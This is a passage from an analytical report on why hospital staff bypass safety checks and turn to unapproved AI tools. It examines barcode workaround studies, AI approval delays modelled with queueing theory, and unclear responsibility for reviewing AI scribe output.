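Her experience would also make skipping checks seem safer than it is. If she skipped every check, she would let a serious error through on only about one shift in ten, and even those errors might not hurt anyone. After a month, she could honestly say that she had stopped checking and nothing had gone wrong.

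Real checks can have similarly rare benefits. At four of the hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied, barcode warnings apparently made staff change what they were doing nearly four times per 1,000 scans. This added up to 23,828 warnings over a year, which gives the hospitals a strong reason to favor scanning. But a nurse who gets one useful warning in about 250 scans may find scanning less worthwhile.

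The hospital can change the doctor's choice by making checks shorter or requiring fewer of them. The table compares three rules under the same invented assumptions. In this example, a 30-second check finds half of the serious errors, and the five riskiest notes in a shift, perhaps those that change a prescription, contain 80% of the serious errors.

| Rule | Checking time per shift | Serious errors caught in 100 shifts | Serious errors missed in 100 shifts | Checking time per error caught |
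|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds on all 20 notes | 30 minutes | 10 | 0 | 5 hours |
| 30 seconds on all 20 notes | 10 minutes | 5 | 5 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 90 seconds on the 5 riskiest notes | 7.5 minutes | 8 | 2 | About 1 hour 35 minutes |

The full check catches the most errors if the doctor always does it. If she is so rushed that she skips a random half of the notes, she catches only five errors. She would catch more by checking just the five riskiest notes every time. A stricter rule can therefore protect patients less than a lighter one.

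This result depends on the hospital knowing which notes are risky, but a scribe can put a wrong drug name into a note that looks routine. An English hospital that adopted the lighter rule would also go against NHS England's guidance to check every note. It could still shorten the check, for instance by having the software highlight every drug and dose, or give doctors the 30 minutes by booking fewer patients.

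### Does workload predict bypassing?

If time pressure causes staff to bypass safety checks, busier staff should bypass them more often. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues tested this in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), using data from four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. Three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their drug rounds and recorded 5,793 doses. The nurses knew they were being observed, but not exactly what the students were recording.

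The nurses used at least one workaround for 62.7% of doses. The rate was 45% when each nurse on the ward had five patients or fewer, and 85% when each had six or more. After van der Veen and colleagues adjusted for time of day, ward type, drug type and several other differences, the odds of a workaround were still 5.6 times as high with the heavier load (plausible range 2.9 to 10.8).

This effect is large, but workload may not explain all of it. Nurses at two of the hospitals had four or five patients on average, while those at the other two had six or seven, and each hospital used different barcode software. The analysis accounted for differences between wards and between nurses, but had no separate term for the hospital. Some of the apparent effect of workload could therefore come from clumsier software or laxer management at the two busier hospitals.

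The study's other signs of busyness are mixed. Workarounds were much more common in the evening than in the morning, which van der Veen and colleagues think may reflect busier hours. They were also more common on Mondays, Wednesdays and Saturdays than on Sundays, but the differences between Sunday and the other three days could be due to chance. Patients who needed three or more drugs, and so took longer, were no more likely to get a dose with a workaround than patients who needed only one drug.

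Urgency seems to matter as well as the number of patients. *Defining the methodological challenges and opportunities for an effective science* describes a survey at two well-regarded children's hospitals, in which staff reported more violations of medication checks in emergencies than in routine work. Violation levels were similar at both hospitals, so one badly run hospital does not explain the difference. However, staff may find it easier to admit breaking a rule in an emergency, when they have a good excuse.

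The evidence on AI so far is less direct. Users of unapproved tools in the Wolters Kluwer survey often said they wanted a faster workflow, but people with plenty of time can want that too, so we can't tell from this whether busier staff used the tools more. A hospital could test whether time pressure shortens the review of AI scribe drafts by comparing how long drafts stay open before approval on busy and quiet shifts. The measure would be rough, since a doctor can leave a draft open while she does something else, but a draft approved after three seconds is unlikely to have been read carefully.

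### Other explanations

In the Dutch study, nearly half of the doses involved a workaround even when nurses had five or fewer patients each, so a heavy workload can't be the whole explanation. Faulty or missing equipment was probably another cause. Over a quarter of the workarounds concerned scanning the patient, for instance because the patient had no barcode wristband, and a lighter workload wouldn't fix that.

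Habit may also explain some workarounds. One of Doctor and colleagues' interviewees wanted to keep working the way they had learned to. But van der Veen and colleagues found no clear difference in workaround use between nurses with more than two years' experience and those with less, whereas experienced nurses should use more workarounds if these were mainly habits built up over a career. The comparison is crude, and a new nurse could learn the local shortcuts within weeks. A shortcut that began under time pressure on a busy shift may also continue out of habit on quiet ones. If so, bypassing might not decline until some time after a hospital hired more staff.

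Distrust of management better explains why staff keep quiet about an obstacle than why they work around it. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues had stopped suggesting improvements because nobody seemed to listen. Staff who expect no help from managers are left with the workaround, but they need one only because something is already in their way. Curiosity could easily lead a doctor to try a new chatbot, but it does not explain well why a doctor would approve the fifteenth note of the day without reading it.

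Professional values are the strongest alternative to time pressure as an explanation for workarounds. A physician told Doctor and colleagues that honour and a wish to work humanely meant spending as little time as possible at the computer. *I know I shouldn't but …* connects nurses' workarounds with their wish to be a "good nurse". Some of the nurses it describes left the computer in the corridor and memorised what each patient was due to receive. Staff who think this way might resist a check even when they have time for it, if they believe it insults their judgment or takes them away from the patient.

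Values and time pressure are hard to separate as reasons for skipping a check, because a nurse has to choose between the patient and the check only when time is short. The distinction still affects what a hospital should do, since shortening a check will help staff who accept it but can't fit it in, and will do less for a doctor who thinks it is pointless. A hospital could find out which group is larger by asking staff which checks they would keep if they had unlimited time.

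### From barcodes to AI

The barcode studies are most useful for AI where the oversight step is also a small, repeated task in the middle of clinical work, such as approving a scribe's note. However, in barcode scanning a computer checks the nurse, and the scan either works or fails. A clinician reviewing an AI note is checking the computer, and the only obstacles are the time and attention this takes. Many barcode overrides come from broken scanners and torn labels, which have no real equivalent in reading a note, so better equipment may help less.

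Skipping the review of an AI note also takes less effort than bypassing a barcode check. A nurse who overrides a barcode has to give a reason, and a nurse who wants to avoid that has to print a spare barcode and put it somewhere. Clinicians can approve an AI note without properly reading it in one click. This could make bypassing more common with AI than it was with barcodes, though experiments on how people check AI output are better evidence for that than an analogy.

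Other oversight steps are less like the barcode case. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier research, mentions one study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Staff could do the same with an AI scribe's mistakes, but they may do it because they fear blame, not because they lack time. A new tool is approved only once, and approval can take months, so a faster click would not help.

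The comparison is weakest for shadow AI. A nurse who skips a scan still has to give the drug, so the workaround only removes a delay. A doctor who opens an unapproved chatbot may get a diagnosis she had not considered or a letter she did not have to write. If the chatbot were better than anything the hospital offered, she might use it even with plenty of time and a quick approval process.

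## How slow approval and missing tools lead to unapproved use

A doctor who asks a hospital to approve an AI tool may wait months, because several groups have to review the request and most of the reviewers have other jobs. If the tool runs in a web browser, she can start using it the same day without approval. Researchers have measured some approval delays, but they have much less evidence on whether the delays lead staff to use unapproved tools.

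### A request from intake to contract

At North Country Hospital, a small hospital in rural Vermont, a request for an AI tool starts with a form covering what the tool does, whether it uses patient information, how people will oversee it, which manager will be responsible for it and what it costs (Batchelder and Dale, 2026, *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*). The supplier answers a separate questionnaire on security, validation and bias. A committee of clinicians, IT staff, and compliance and ethics specialists then recommends approval, conditional approval or deferral.

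The hospital set up this committee after it considered buying an AI scribe in early 2025. Physicians asked whether patients had to consent. The hospital normally sought consent for a human scribe, but it was unclear whether this practice applied to an AI scribe, whose recordings would be stored on the supplier's servers. The ethics committee considered the question and recommended seeking consent and creating a dedicated AI group. Batchelder and Dale don't say how long any of this took. Dale co-chairs the AI committee and Batchelder's consulting firm sponsored the article, so they had little reason to dwell on delays.

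Reviewers at each stage of approval look for a different problem. Privacy staff ask where patients' data will go, security staff ask who could get at it, and clinical safety staff list the ways the tool could harm someone. A tool can still fail at the contract stage. CommonSpirit Health, which runs 150 American hospitals, dropped its AI scribe supplier during a renegotiation because the supplier could not meet CommonSpirit's requirements for patient data, according to the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026).

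The best data on how long it takes to buy and introduce hospital AI come from England. In 2023 NHS England gave £21 million to 12 regional imaging networks, covering 66 hospital trusts (the organisations that run NHS hospitals), to introduce AI for chest X-rays and CT scans. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks between March and September 2024 for *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

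Under the programme's plan, networks would agree contracts by November 2023 and begin using the tools in December. The three networks the researchers studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024. Some sites elsewhere started using the tools in May 2024, but only 24 of the 66 trusts had them running by November 2024. By June 2025, 18 months after the planned start, 23 trusts were still waiting.

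Much of the delay occurred before any hospital committee saw the tool. Every network had to answer queries from losing suppliers, some of which alleged bias or took legal action. The networks could choose a tool but could not sign contracts for their trusts, so some appointed a lead trust to manage the contract and others left each trust to complete its own. These arrangements added several weeks.

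Each trust then ran its own checks on data protection and patient safety. Many wouldn't or couldn't accept forms that didn't follow the local template, so project teams repeated similar paperwork for a tool their network had already chosen. Some governance groups met infrequently, so finished paperwork had to wait for the next meeting.

At one trust, the clinical safety officer sped up approval by joining an extended project meeting and assessing the hazard documents there. Dedicated project managers also shortened the wait because they knew whom to approach and had time to arrange the meetings. Trusts without them left these tasks to healthcare staff with full-time jobs or to network staff covering several trusts. Ramsay and colleagues did not measure how many days this saved.

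The study shows that hospitals can be slow to introduce AI, but approval was only one cause of the delay. Technicians often had to connect the same software to a different imaging system at each trust, and the work began during a busy winter. The study also reveals little about shadow AI, since a radiologist can't secretly install X-ray software on the hospital's imaging system. A chatbot would need less technical work, but hospitals could still wait months for the same privacy and safety staff to review it.

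### Why a nearly full committee is slow

A committee can become very slow even when it has enough capacity to review every request. The simplest formula from queueing theory shows why:

W = 1 / (C − A)

W is the average number of months from request to decision, C is the number of reviews the committee can complete in a month, and A is the number of requests that arrive in a month. The table shows the result for a committee that can complete ten reviews a month.

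| Requests per month | Spare capacity per month | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 days |
| 8 | 2 | Half a month |
| 9 | 1 | 1 month |
| 9.5 | 0.5 | 2 months |

Going from 8 requests to 9.5 adds less than a fifth to the workload but quadruples the average time. Requests arrive unevenly, and some take much longer to review than others. A committee with spare capacity soon catches up after a bad week, but one working near its limit carries the backlog for months.

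The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that most reviews are short and a few are very long, and that the committee takes requests one at a time in order. It also assumes that nobody withdraws a request and that the process has run long enough for average waits to stabilize. Real committees break several of these assumptions. If a committee meets once a month, a completed file waits an average of half a month just for the meeting. Some staff also give up. When a doctor withdraws her request and uses an unapproved chatbot instead, the queue gets shorter, so a short queue doesn't prove that approval is working.

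The formula stops working when requests arrive faster than the committee can review them, because the queue then grows without limit. Some American hospitals appear to have this problem. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand* (2025) draws on interviews with leaders from more than 20 health systems and a survey about their committees. Most systems received four to six AI proposals a month, and half made fewer than three decisions. Overall, there were nearly three proposals for every two decisions.

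At that ratio, a committee that received five proposals a month would have about 20 undecided after a year. If it took them in order, the newest would wait another six months. More than three-quarters of the systems ran the whole process with the equivalent of two or fewer full-time staff. Elion helps hospitals vet technology, so it benefits if they feel overwhelmed. Its published summary also does not give the number of survey responses.

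A separate route for low-risk tools can shorten the committee's queue, but the hospital has to staff it. Suppose the committee that receives 9.5 requests a month sends half of them to another route. By the queue formula, its average time drops from two months to about six days. If the hospital instead split the committee into two panels that could each complete five full reviews a month, each panel would receive 4.75 requests a month. Both would be almost full, and the average time would rise to four months.

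The gain therefore depends on making low-risk reviews lighter. Suppose a full review takes 40 hours of staff time and a light one takes five. A route that can handle ten light reviews a month needs 50 hours, and its requests would also take about six days. If the hospital took those hours from the committee instead of hiring, the committee could complete 8.75 full reviews a month and would take about eight days on average. These hours are invented, and a hospital would need to measure its own to predict the time saved.

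### What the Swedish physicians reported

Even a two-month wait leads to shadow AI only if staff work around it. Petersson and colleagues provide the most detailed account of what doctors do with unapproved tools. Their polling company invited 557 eligible Swedish physicians from an online panel, and 357 (64%) completed the questionnaire, for which each was paid about $148. All of them already used AI, so the study can't show how common such use is.

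The physicians answered four open questions: how AI had changed their work, which AI functions could make it easier, what had mainly influenced their decision to use AI or not, and what challenges they saw in introducing AI. The researchers did not ask about unapproved tools, but they noticed mentions of them while sorting the answers and restarted the analysis to examine them.

The researchers found that physicians used AI for four purposes. In clinical work, physicians asked ChatGPT about rare conditions and symptoms that were hard to interpret, and one found that it worked better in English than in Swedish. In administrative work, one physician entered information from complex radiology reports to produce letters patients could understand. Others used AI to keep up with research in their field. The fourth purpose was curiosity, and several physicians had programmed their own tools. The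 researchers did not count how many physicians gave each purpose.

Petersson and colleagues interpret the unapproved use as a response to missing tools and slow institutions. The physicians' answers partly support the claim about missing tools, because some listed things they wanted but didn't have, such as an overview of a patient's medication or help choosing a treatment when many factors mattered. The claim about slow approval has much weaker support, because the survey didn't include questions about why anyone had avoided the approval process or whether they had tried it.

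In their summary of the reasons for shadow AI, the researchers mark which reasons come from their own data and which come from earlier publications. They attribute the wish to bypass lengthy approval to an earlier publication, and they mark only curiosity as their own finding.

Faster approval would not help if a tool is missing because nobody has asked for it or because the hospital has rejected it, as may sometimes be the case. The physicians answered the survey only about a year after ChatGPT appeared, so some may have started using it before even a fast committee could have reached a decision. Under European law, a Swedish hospital also could not make ChatGPT a lawful diagnostic tool just by speeding up its own approval process. The Wolters Kluwer survey can't show how much faster approval would help, because its figures combine the lack of an approved tool with a preference for better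 functions.

A better survey would ask each user of an unapproved tool whether they had requested it, how long they had waited, and whether they would have stopped using it if the hospital had offered an equivalent. The last answer would be hypothetical, but the first two would show whether slow approval came before the unapproved use.

### Speed and public trust

In their reply to the Swedish study, Rader and Brownstein agree that slow institutions leave clinicians to find their own tools, but argue that a hospital also needs the trust of patients and staff. They describe four combinations of speed and trust.

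| | Little effort to build trust | Strong effort to build trust |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow response** | Staff quietly use unapproved tools, and both unmet needs and unmonitored risks grow | The process is open and well meant, but tools come too late and staff keep working around it |
| **Fast response** | Tools arrive quickly without regulatory legitimacy or clear explanation, and may provoke a backlash | Staff get approved tools that people trust, and have less reason to look elsewhere |

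The NHS Federated Data Platform, a national data system NHS England bought from the American company Palantir, is their example of a fast response with too little trust. NHS England credits it with about 110,000 extra patients treated in operating theatres and a 15% reduction in discharge delays. But over about four months in mid-2026, roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records through the national opt-out. In July, a parliamentary committee recommended that the government prepare to drop the platform in February 2027, when the contract allows it.

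This example supports the argument only loosely. A minister linked the withdrawals to press coverage of Palantir's role, so patients may have objected to the supplier rather than the speed. The platform is also not a tool doctors had been using without permission. Rader and Brownstein offer no data on whether patients' trust affects what clinicians do, so the table is best read as a set of predictions. One prediction is plausible even without the NHS case. If a public backlash forces a hospital to withdraw an approved tool, staff who relied on it may look for a replacement on their phones.

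### Lighter review and decision deadlines

Some American hospitals already sort AI requests by risk. At Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania, a little more than half of requests are low risk and get what its chief medical information officer, Benjamin Hohmuth, calls a "pretty light touch". Patient-facing tools and those with less human oversight get a fuller evaluation and a monitoring plan. Jefferson Health, by contrast, has set up ten subcommittees. Both accounts come from This Week Health's *Less “Magic,” More Augmentation* (2026), a write-up of a webinar sponsored by the AI scribe maker Abridge. Neither health system gave its approval times, so we can't tell which one approves tools faster.

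Hospitals also need a rule for deciding what is low risk. North Country's rule is simple: its fast track takes only administrative tools that play no part in diagnosis or other decisions about patient care. Kumar, Sporn and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Healthcare AI Governance*, propose a more elaborate one. Reviewers score a tool from 0 to 1 on its clinical impact (CI), the sensitivity of its data (DS) and how much the hospital depends on it (OD), then combine the scores:

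R = √(CI² + DS² + OD²)

A tool with R below 0.2 has minimal risk, and one at 0.8 or above has critical risk, with three tiers in between. The formula doesn't fit the examples well. Kumar and colleagues place medical transcription in the low-risk tier, between 0.2 and 0.4. But transcription software handles whole consultations, and if reviewers gave it 0.9 for data sensitivity, R would be at least 0.9, which is critical. A tool that scored 0.5 on all three scales would also be rated critical, with an R of 0.87. A hospital that used the formula as printed to shorten its approval queue would lengthen it instead, because too many requests would go to the fullest review.

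Kumar and colleagues also suggest that shadow AI tools could be certified after the fact if they prove safe and effective in real use. This would give staff a reason to disclose the tools they use, but it could also reward them for skipping approval, and someone would have to collect evidence from unmonitored use. Kumar and colleagues have not tested either proposal.

Hospitals can set deadlines to reduce approval delays. Intermountain Health, which has 33 hospitals, aims to go from an idea to a decision in 30 days. Each team handles AI in its own area, so one central committee doesn't have to see everything. The American Hospital Association reports the target but not how often the teams meet it. A deadline also doesn't increase the number of requests a team can properly review. Teams with too many requests could meet it only by reviewing each one less thoroughly or rejecting more, so a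 hospital should track its rejection rate and how thorough its reviews are, as well as how long they take.

None of these hospitals has published figures on unapproved use from before and after the change, or compared itself with a similar hospital that kept its old process.

### Supervised trials

Petersson and colleagues recommend giving clinicians a place to try AI tools under supervision before the hospital decides whether to adopt them. For example, a doctor could test a chatbot on cases with identifying details removed while privacy and safety staff watched for problems. Curious staff would have somewhere to experiment, and the committee would get evidence that a supplier's questionnaire can't provide.

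European law will require every member state to have a national trial scheme, called a regulatory sandbox, by August 2027. Rader and Brownstein see these sandboxes as a way to validate high-risk systems under official supervision. A national scheme probably won't help a doctor who wants to try a new chatbot next week, so hospitals would still need trial areas of their own.

In January and February 2026, clinicians in one division of Mayo Clinic could opt in to ChatGPT Enterprise, a version of ChatGPT for organisations (Souaid, Ryu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*). Twenty-eight joined at the start and seven more before the second month. In an early survey, 18 of 20 respondents said they used it at least once per working day, as did 15 of 17 at the end.

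Their use of the tool seemed to change. Eleven of the 20 early respondents mentioned clinical reasoning, compared with five of the 17 at the end, when documents and summaries were the most common use. This might mean that clinicians learned where the tool was reliable, which is the purpose of a trial area. But the researchers could not match answers across the anonymous surveys, so the change may instead reflect different people replying the second time.

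Several clinicians still preferred tools linked to medical evidence, such as OpenEvidence, for high-stakes questions, which suggests that one approved chatbot won't replace every outside tool. But Souaid and colleagues did not ask how often participants used tools the clinic had not approved, before or during the pilot.

### Approved chatbots

Boston Children's Hospital has published the longest record of an approved chatbot's use. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, by Rader, Brownstein and colleagues, covers the first 14 months. About 15,800 employees could ask for access, and 2,149 (13.6%) did. A third of those who asked never logged in, and others logged in but never typed anything. Only 1,134 people, about 7% of staff, ever used it.

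The hospital's request process and the chatbot's limits may have put people off. Staff had to fill in a request form and explain what they wanted the chatbot for. It had no internet search, and new models arrived several months late. Each user also had a monthly limit, and some said they were "stressed" or "worried" about running out. Among 142 people who had stopped or never started, half said they had not had time to explore it and 22% could not work out how to use it. These replies came from only about a tenth of the people the hospital asked.

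Some of them also said that they had another AI platform or didn't need one secure enough for patient data. The study did not record whether staff used consumer chatbots, so we don't know whether the other 93% had no interest in AI or were using something better. The hospital most needed to know this because it had launched the chatbot as an alternative to consumer tools.

Staff at a German hospital showed somewhat more interest, though the hospital counted registrations and invited a narrower group. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that University Medicine Magdeburg launched on its own servers in March 2025. Of 1,484 staff in the groups it targeted, 322 had registered when the researchers surveyed users two months later. Of the 91 who gave complete answers, 57 used it at least weekly, and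 some complained of false answers such as invented references. The researchers surveyed only registered users and did not ask about public chatbots, so again it is unknown whether staff used those less.

People may not use the proper tool even when it is available. Black and colleagues point out that Stanford's children's hospital offered clinicians tools designed for their role, yet clinicians probably asked some of the clinical questions in the staff chatbot.

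### Tools inside the patient record

To use a separate chatbot, a doctor has to leave the patient's record, copy information across and copy the answer back. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, avoided this by building an assistant into its record system. Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025), in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, explain that the assistant can read a patient's notes and test results, search medical literature, and link each answer to its sources. No patient data leave the hospital's network.

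In a one-month pilot, 18 of 28 senior physicians used the assistant daily and five gave up after trying it. In a quarter of the 482 conversations, physicians asked for possible diagnoses, which many of the Swedish physicians also wanted from ChatGPT. The hospital then offered the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May and October 2025, 1,028 people used it for 14,910 conversations, and 561 of them used it at least weekly.

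An ethics committee classed the project as a practice study, which did not need a formal trial protocol. The data protection officer reviewed it, the medical leadership authorised it, and the hospital notified the Belgian medicines agency that it was an in-house medical device. European law allows hospitals to make devices for their own use if they meet safety and quality requirements. This gives hospitals a legal way to provide the diagnostic help that the Swedish physicians were getting from an uncertified chatbot.

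The server cost $400,000, which the hospital spreads across several projects. Griot and colleagues estimate that a smaller model could run on equipment costing under $50,000, but a small hospital would still need people to build, test and maintain the system.

Brussels gained almost as many users in five months as Boston did in 14, but this may not mean that staff prefer a tool inside the record. The Boston staff had to request access, and they had older models. The Brussels study had no comparison group and did not measure the use of outside tools. A hospital could isolate the effect of putting the tool inside the record by giving two similar groups of wards the same model, with one group using it there and the other in a separate window.

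No study of these remedies shows that use of shadow AI fell. The hospitals recorded how much staff used the approved tool, but a doctor can use that tool for letters and still ask an unapproved one about diagnoses. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) finds that proposals for governing clinical AI more broadly also tend to lack data from working systems.

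The missing study would be fairly easy to design. A hospital could introduce an approved chatbot on randomly chosen wards first, and anonymously survey staff on every ward about outside tools before and after. It could also count connections to outside chatbots as a rough check on the answers.

### Do fast routes let risky tools through?

Critics of fast approval can argue that a hospital eager to stop shadow AI might approve tools it should have rejected. Kumar and colleagues similarly warn that streamlined adoption could leave poorly funded hospitals relying on inadequately validated AI. Full reviews do stop some proposals. CommonSpirit's committee, for example, has rejected 17.

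Sorting tools by risk is also harder than it looks, because a tool that seems clerical can affect care. At Intermountain, an AI summary of a patient's record turned a nurse's note about housekeeping staff preparing a room into a statement that the care team had "cleaned the patient". That error was harmless and easy to spot, but the same tool could misreport a treatment just as fluently, so it would be risky for a hospital to fast-track all summarising software. North Country's rule helps only if the person filling in the form knows how colleagues will use the tool.

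Hospitals can try to make up for a lighter review by monitoring the tool more closely afterwards. North Country re-evaluates tools every year and after major upgrades. But monitoring is weak in many places, and Hohmuth admits that Geisinger's means of monitoring AI lag behind the AI it uses. Staff feedback won't solve this. In the Brussels pilot, physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers, and feedback declined further once the whole hospital had the assistant. The critics' objection would be valid for a fast route without working monitoring.

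But approval can be slow without being thorough. The English trusts spent much of their time on supplier disputes, duplicate forms and waiting for meetings, none of which made the tools safer. Their work also did not establish whether such tools help patients. A randomised trial in five NHS trusts later tested AI that moves abnormal chest X-rays up the queue. Radiologists reported X-rays after a median of 34 hours instead of 47, but patients did not get a cancer diagnosis significantly faster, according to Clinical Services Journal's *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*. The government has nonetheless promised £20 million to bring AI chest X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029, as Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026) reports.

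The risk of fast approval also depends on what staff can do while they wait. They can't use X-ray software until the hospital installs it, so a delay protects patients if the product is bad but deprives them of its benefits if it is good. But doctors can use a chatbot or scribe app on their own phones without approval. For those tools, a quick, limited approval that requires patient data to be kept secure and excludes diagnostic uses until someone has tested them may carry less risk than a six-month review.

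## How unclear mandates shape what staff do

Fast approval doesn't help much if a doctor doesn't know whom to ask or whether her use of AI needs approval. Mandates can be unclear because the organisation has no rule, nobody is responsible for a check, people disagree about which rules cover a tool, or leaders give conflicting orders. Each of these problems encourages different behaviour.

### No rule

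Staff with no rule to follow use their own judgement. Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,005 British general practitioners in January 2025 for *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*. A quarter had used generative AI, the kind that composes text, in their clinical work. Of these users, most had tried ChatGPT, 35% used AI to write up appointments, and 27% used it to suggest possible diagnoses.

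Few GPs had heard much from their employers about these tools. Of all the GPs, 85% said their employer had not encouraged the tools in the past year and 91% said their employer had not prohibited them, so at least three-quarters had received neither encouragement nor a ban. Another 3% said their employer had prohibited the tools, and 95% had received no training from their employer.

That doesn't prove that their practices had no rules. Blease and colleagues did not ask about written policies, and a practice could permit AI for letters without encouraging anyone to use it. The word "employer" also fits GPs poorly, because 44% of the respondents were partners, who jointly run their practices and could often have written the missing rules themselves.

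GPs whose employer had prohibited AI were more likely to use it than those whose employer had not. Blease and colleagues call this worrying, but only 35 GPs reported a ban. Some practices might also have banned chatbots because their doctors were already using them, and doctors who use chatbots have more reason to notice a ban.

A year later, use had doubled. In *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026) found that 52% of 1,004 GPs used generative AI in January 2026. ChatGPT users rose from 176 to 351, and users of Heidi, an AI scribe, rose from 44 to 242. The 2026 results do not cover employers' rules, so the growth could reflect wider permission or better tools.

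Among doctors who used AI, 47% of locums, who fill in temporarily at different practices, asked it for possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of partners. Partners more often used it for letters and live note-taking. A locum may be unable to set up an AI scribe at a practice where she works only briefly, but she can use ChatGPT on her phone. She may also not know what the practice allows. If so, the doctors with the least settled rules are using AI for some of the riskiest tasks. This explanation is speculative, because only 66 locums in the survey used AI and the researchers did not ask what rules they worked under.

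Staff do not always welcome this freedom. For *Artificial intelligence in psychiatric care and education*, Poremski, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 clinicians at Singapore's national psychiatric hospital between May and July 2025. Patients had asked one nurse whether they could run their own AI scribe during a session, alongside the nurse's. The nurse knew of no rule and refused, but thought the right answer might differ for another patient and would have preferred guidelines from the organisation. A psychiatrist wanted the department to agree on a tool so that using it would not be a "unilateral decision".

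Government-built tools that could handle some patient data were available, but most participants used ChatGPT or other commercial tools because these performed better. The interviews may overstate the demand for guidance because the researchers recruited people interested in AI, and the interviewer already knew nine of the participants and had worked on local AI policy.

Approved tools can also lack clear rules for use. For *Use First, Trust Later?*, Raz, Inbar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 65 managers and physicians, mostly radiologists, at four Israeli hospitals that used AI to analyse scans. Regulators assess such software before it goes on sale, but many interviewees complained that they had no clear rules for using it afterwards. They worried about becoming the AI's quality testers. At night, one doctor filtered out bleeding alerts because the software raised too many. Managers told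 physicians to adjust the alert threshold to suit their needs.

The threshold determines how suspicious a scan must look before the software raises an alert. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real bleeds, so changing it is a decision about patient safety. These doctors had their managers' permission and were not bypassing anything. But if a hospital does not say how many missed bleeds it will accept, each doctor has to decide alone, and two doctors on the same rota could choose differently.

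### No owner

Suppose five doctors share an AI scribe that has started to confuse two drugs. Someone needs to check a sample of notes against what patients were taking and report the results to the safety team. Any of the five could do it, but each would prefer that a colleague did. People feel less obliged to act when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

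Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, analysed the problem as a game. In this example, n people could do a check. A person who checks loses c, and if nobody checks, each person loses b, which is more than c. The chance that any one person does not check is q.

Someone who checks pays c for certain. Someone who doesn't check loses b only if none of the other n − 1 people checks, so the average loss is b × q^(n − 1). If checking were the cheaper choice, everyone would check, and each person could then safely stop. If skipping were cheaper, nobody would check, and each person would then have a reason to start. When everyone behaves alike, the situation is stable only if the two choices cost the same:

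c = b × q^(n − 1)

This gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). Nobody checks if all n people skip it, and the chance of that is:

q^n = (c/b)^(n/(n − 1))

The table shows the results when the burden of a check is a fifth of the loss from a missed check (c/b = 0.2). The formula does not apply to a person working alone, who always checks because the burden is smaller than the loss.

| People who could check | Chance that a given person checks | Chance that nobody checks |
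|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The group also wastes effort, because with five people, two or more do the same check over half of the time. Each person loses c on average whether or not they check, so the five lose 5c between them. If one of them always did the check, the group would lose only c.

The model assumes that one check is enough and that everyone has the same costs, decides at the same time without talking, cares only about their own losses and expects the others to reason the same way. Hospital teams can talk to each other, which should help. But the patient bears most of the harm from a missed error, so b may be small for staff. If b is smaller than c, the model predicts that nobody will check, even someone working alone. Besides naming one person to check, the hospital would then have to make the check easier or give that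 person a stronger reason to do it.

Experiments support only part of the theory. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted. But larger groups were less likely to end up with no volunteer, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The researchers could explain this by allowing for some randomness in people's choices.

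Some people also like to be the one who helps. In *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), everyone in a group received a $10 bonus except one member, and any of the others could help that person by giving up $1 or $4. Between 15% and 36% of people volunteered at the first possible moment, even though someone else might have paid. The proportion was lowest when helping cost $4 and was anonymous.

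If 15% of hospital staff were like this, a randomly chosen team of five would have a 44% chance of including none of them, but a department of 50 would almost always have at least one. The 13% in the table is therefore not a forecast for a real ward. Some of the Israeli hospitals relied on such enthusiasts, radiologists known as "champions", to help supervise the AI. That supervision may stop when the enthusiast changes jobs.

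In Singapore, a social worker told Poremski and colleagues that several groups were promoting AI at once, and that it was unclear who led the work or whom to contact. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had a similar problem with its two authorised chatbots. In January 2026, the VA Office of Inspector General warned in *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* that VA's health service was running AI through an informal collaboration between the acting director of its National AI Institute, which had three staff, and the chief AI officer in the IT department. Their teams had not coordinated with VA's National Center for Patient Safety when they introduced the chatbots for clinical use.

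The patient safety centre had tried to get involved. Its AI lead told inspectors about one meeting and further attempts to make contact, none of which led to a joint working group. In 2025 the centre also asked the Defense Health Agency, which shares VA's incident reporting system, to add AI to the list of causes that staff can select. The agency had not formally decided by the time of the review. The centre's willingness to help made little difference because it had no formal role in decisions about the chatbots. The volunteer's dilemma does not explain this failure, since the centre did volunteer.

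Inspectors then searched the reporting system, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, for any mention of AI and found none, according to the VA Office of Inspector General's full report of June 2026. Staff were clearly interested in the chatbots, since 10,997 people were active on a single VA discussion site about them over 90 days. The chatbots may still have caused errors, because a safety manager could record an incident by its effect on the patient without mentioning the chatbot, as the centre's AI lead acknowledged. VA also had no way to identify records that staff had written with AI and check them afterwards.

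### A disputed category

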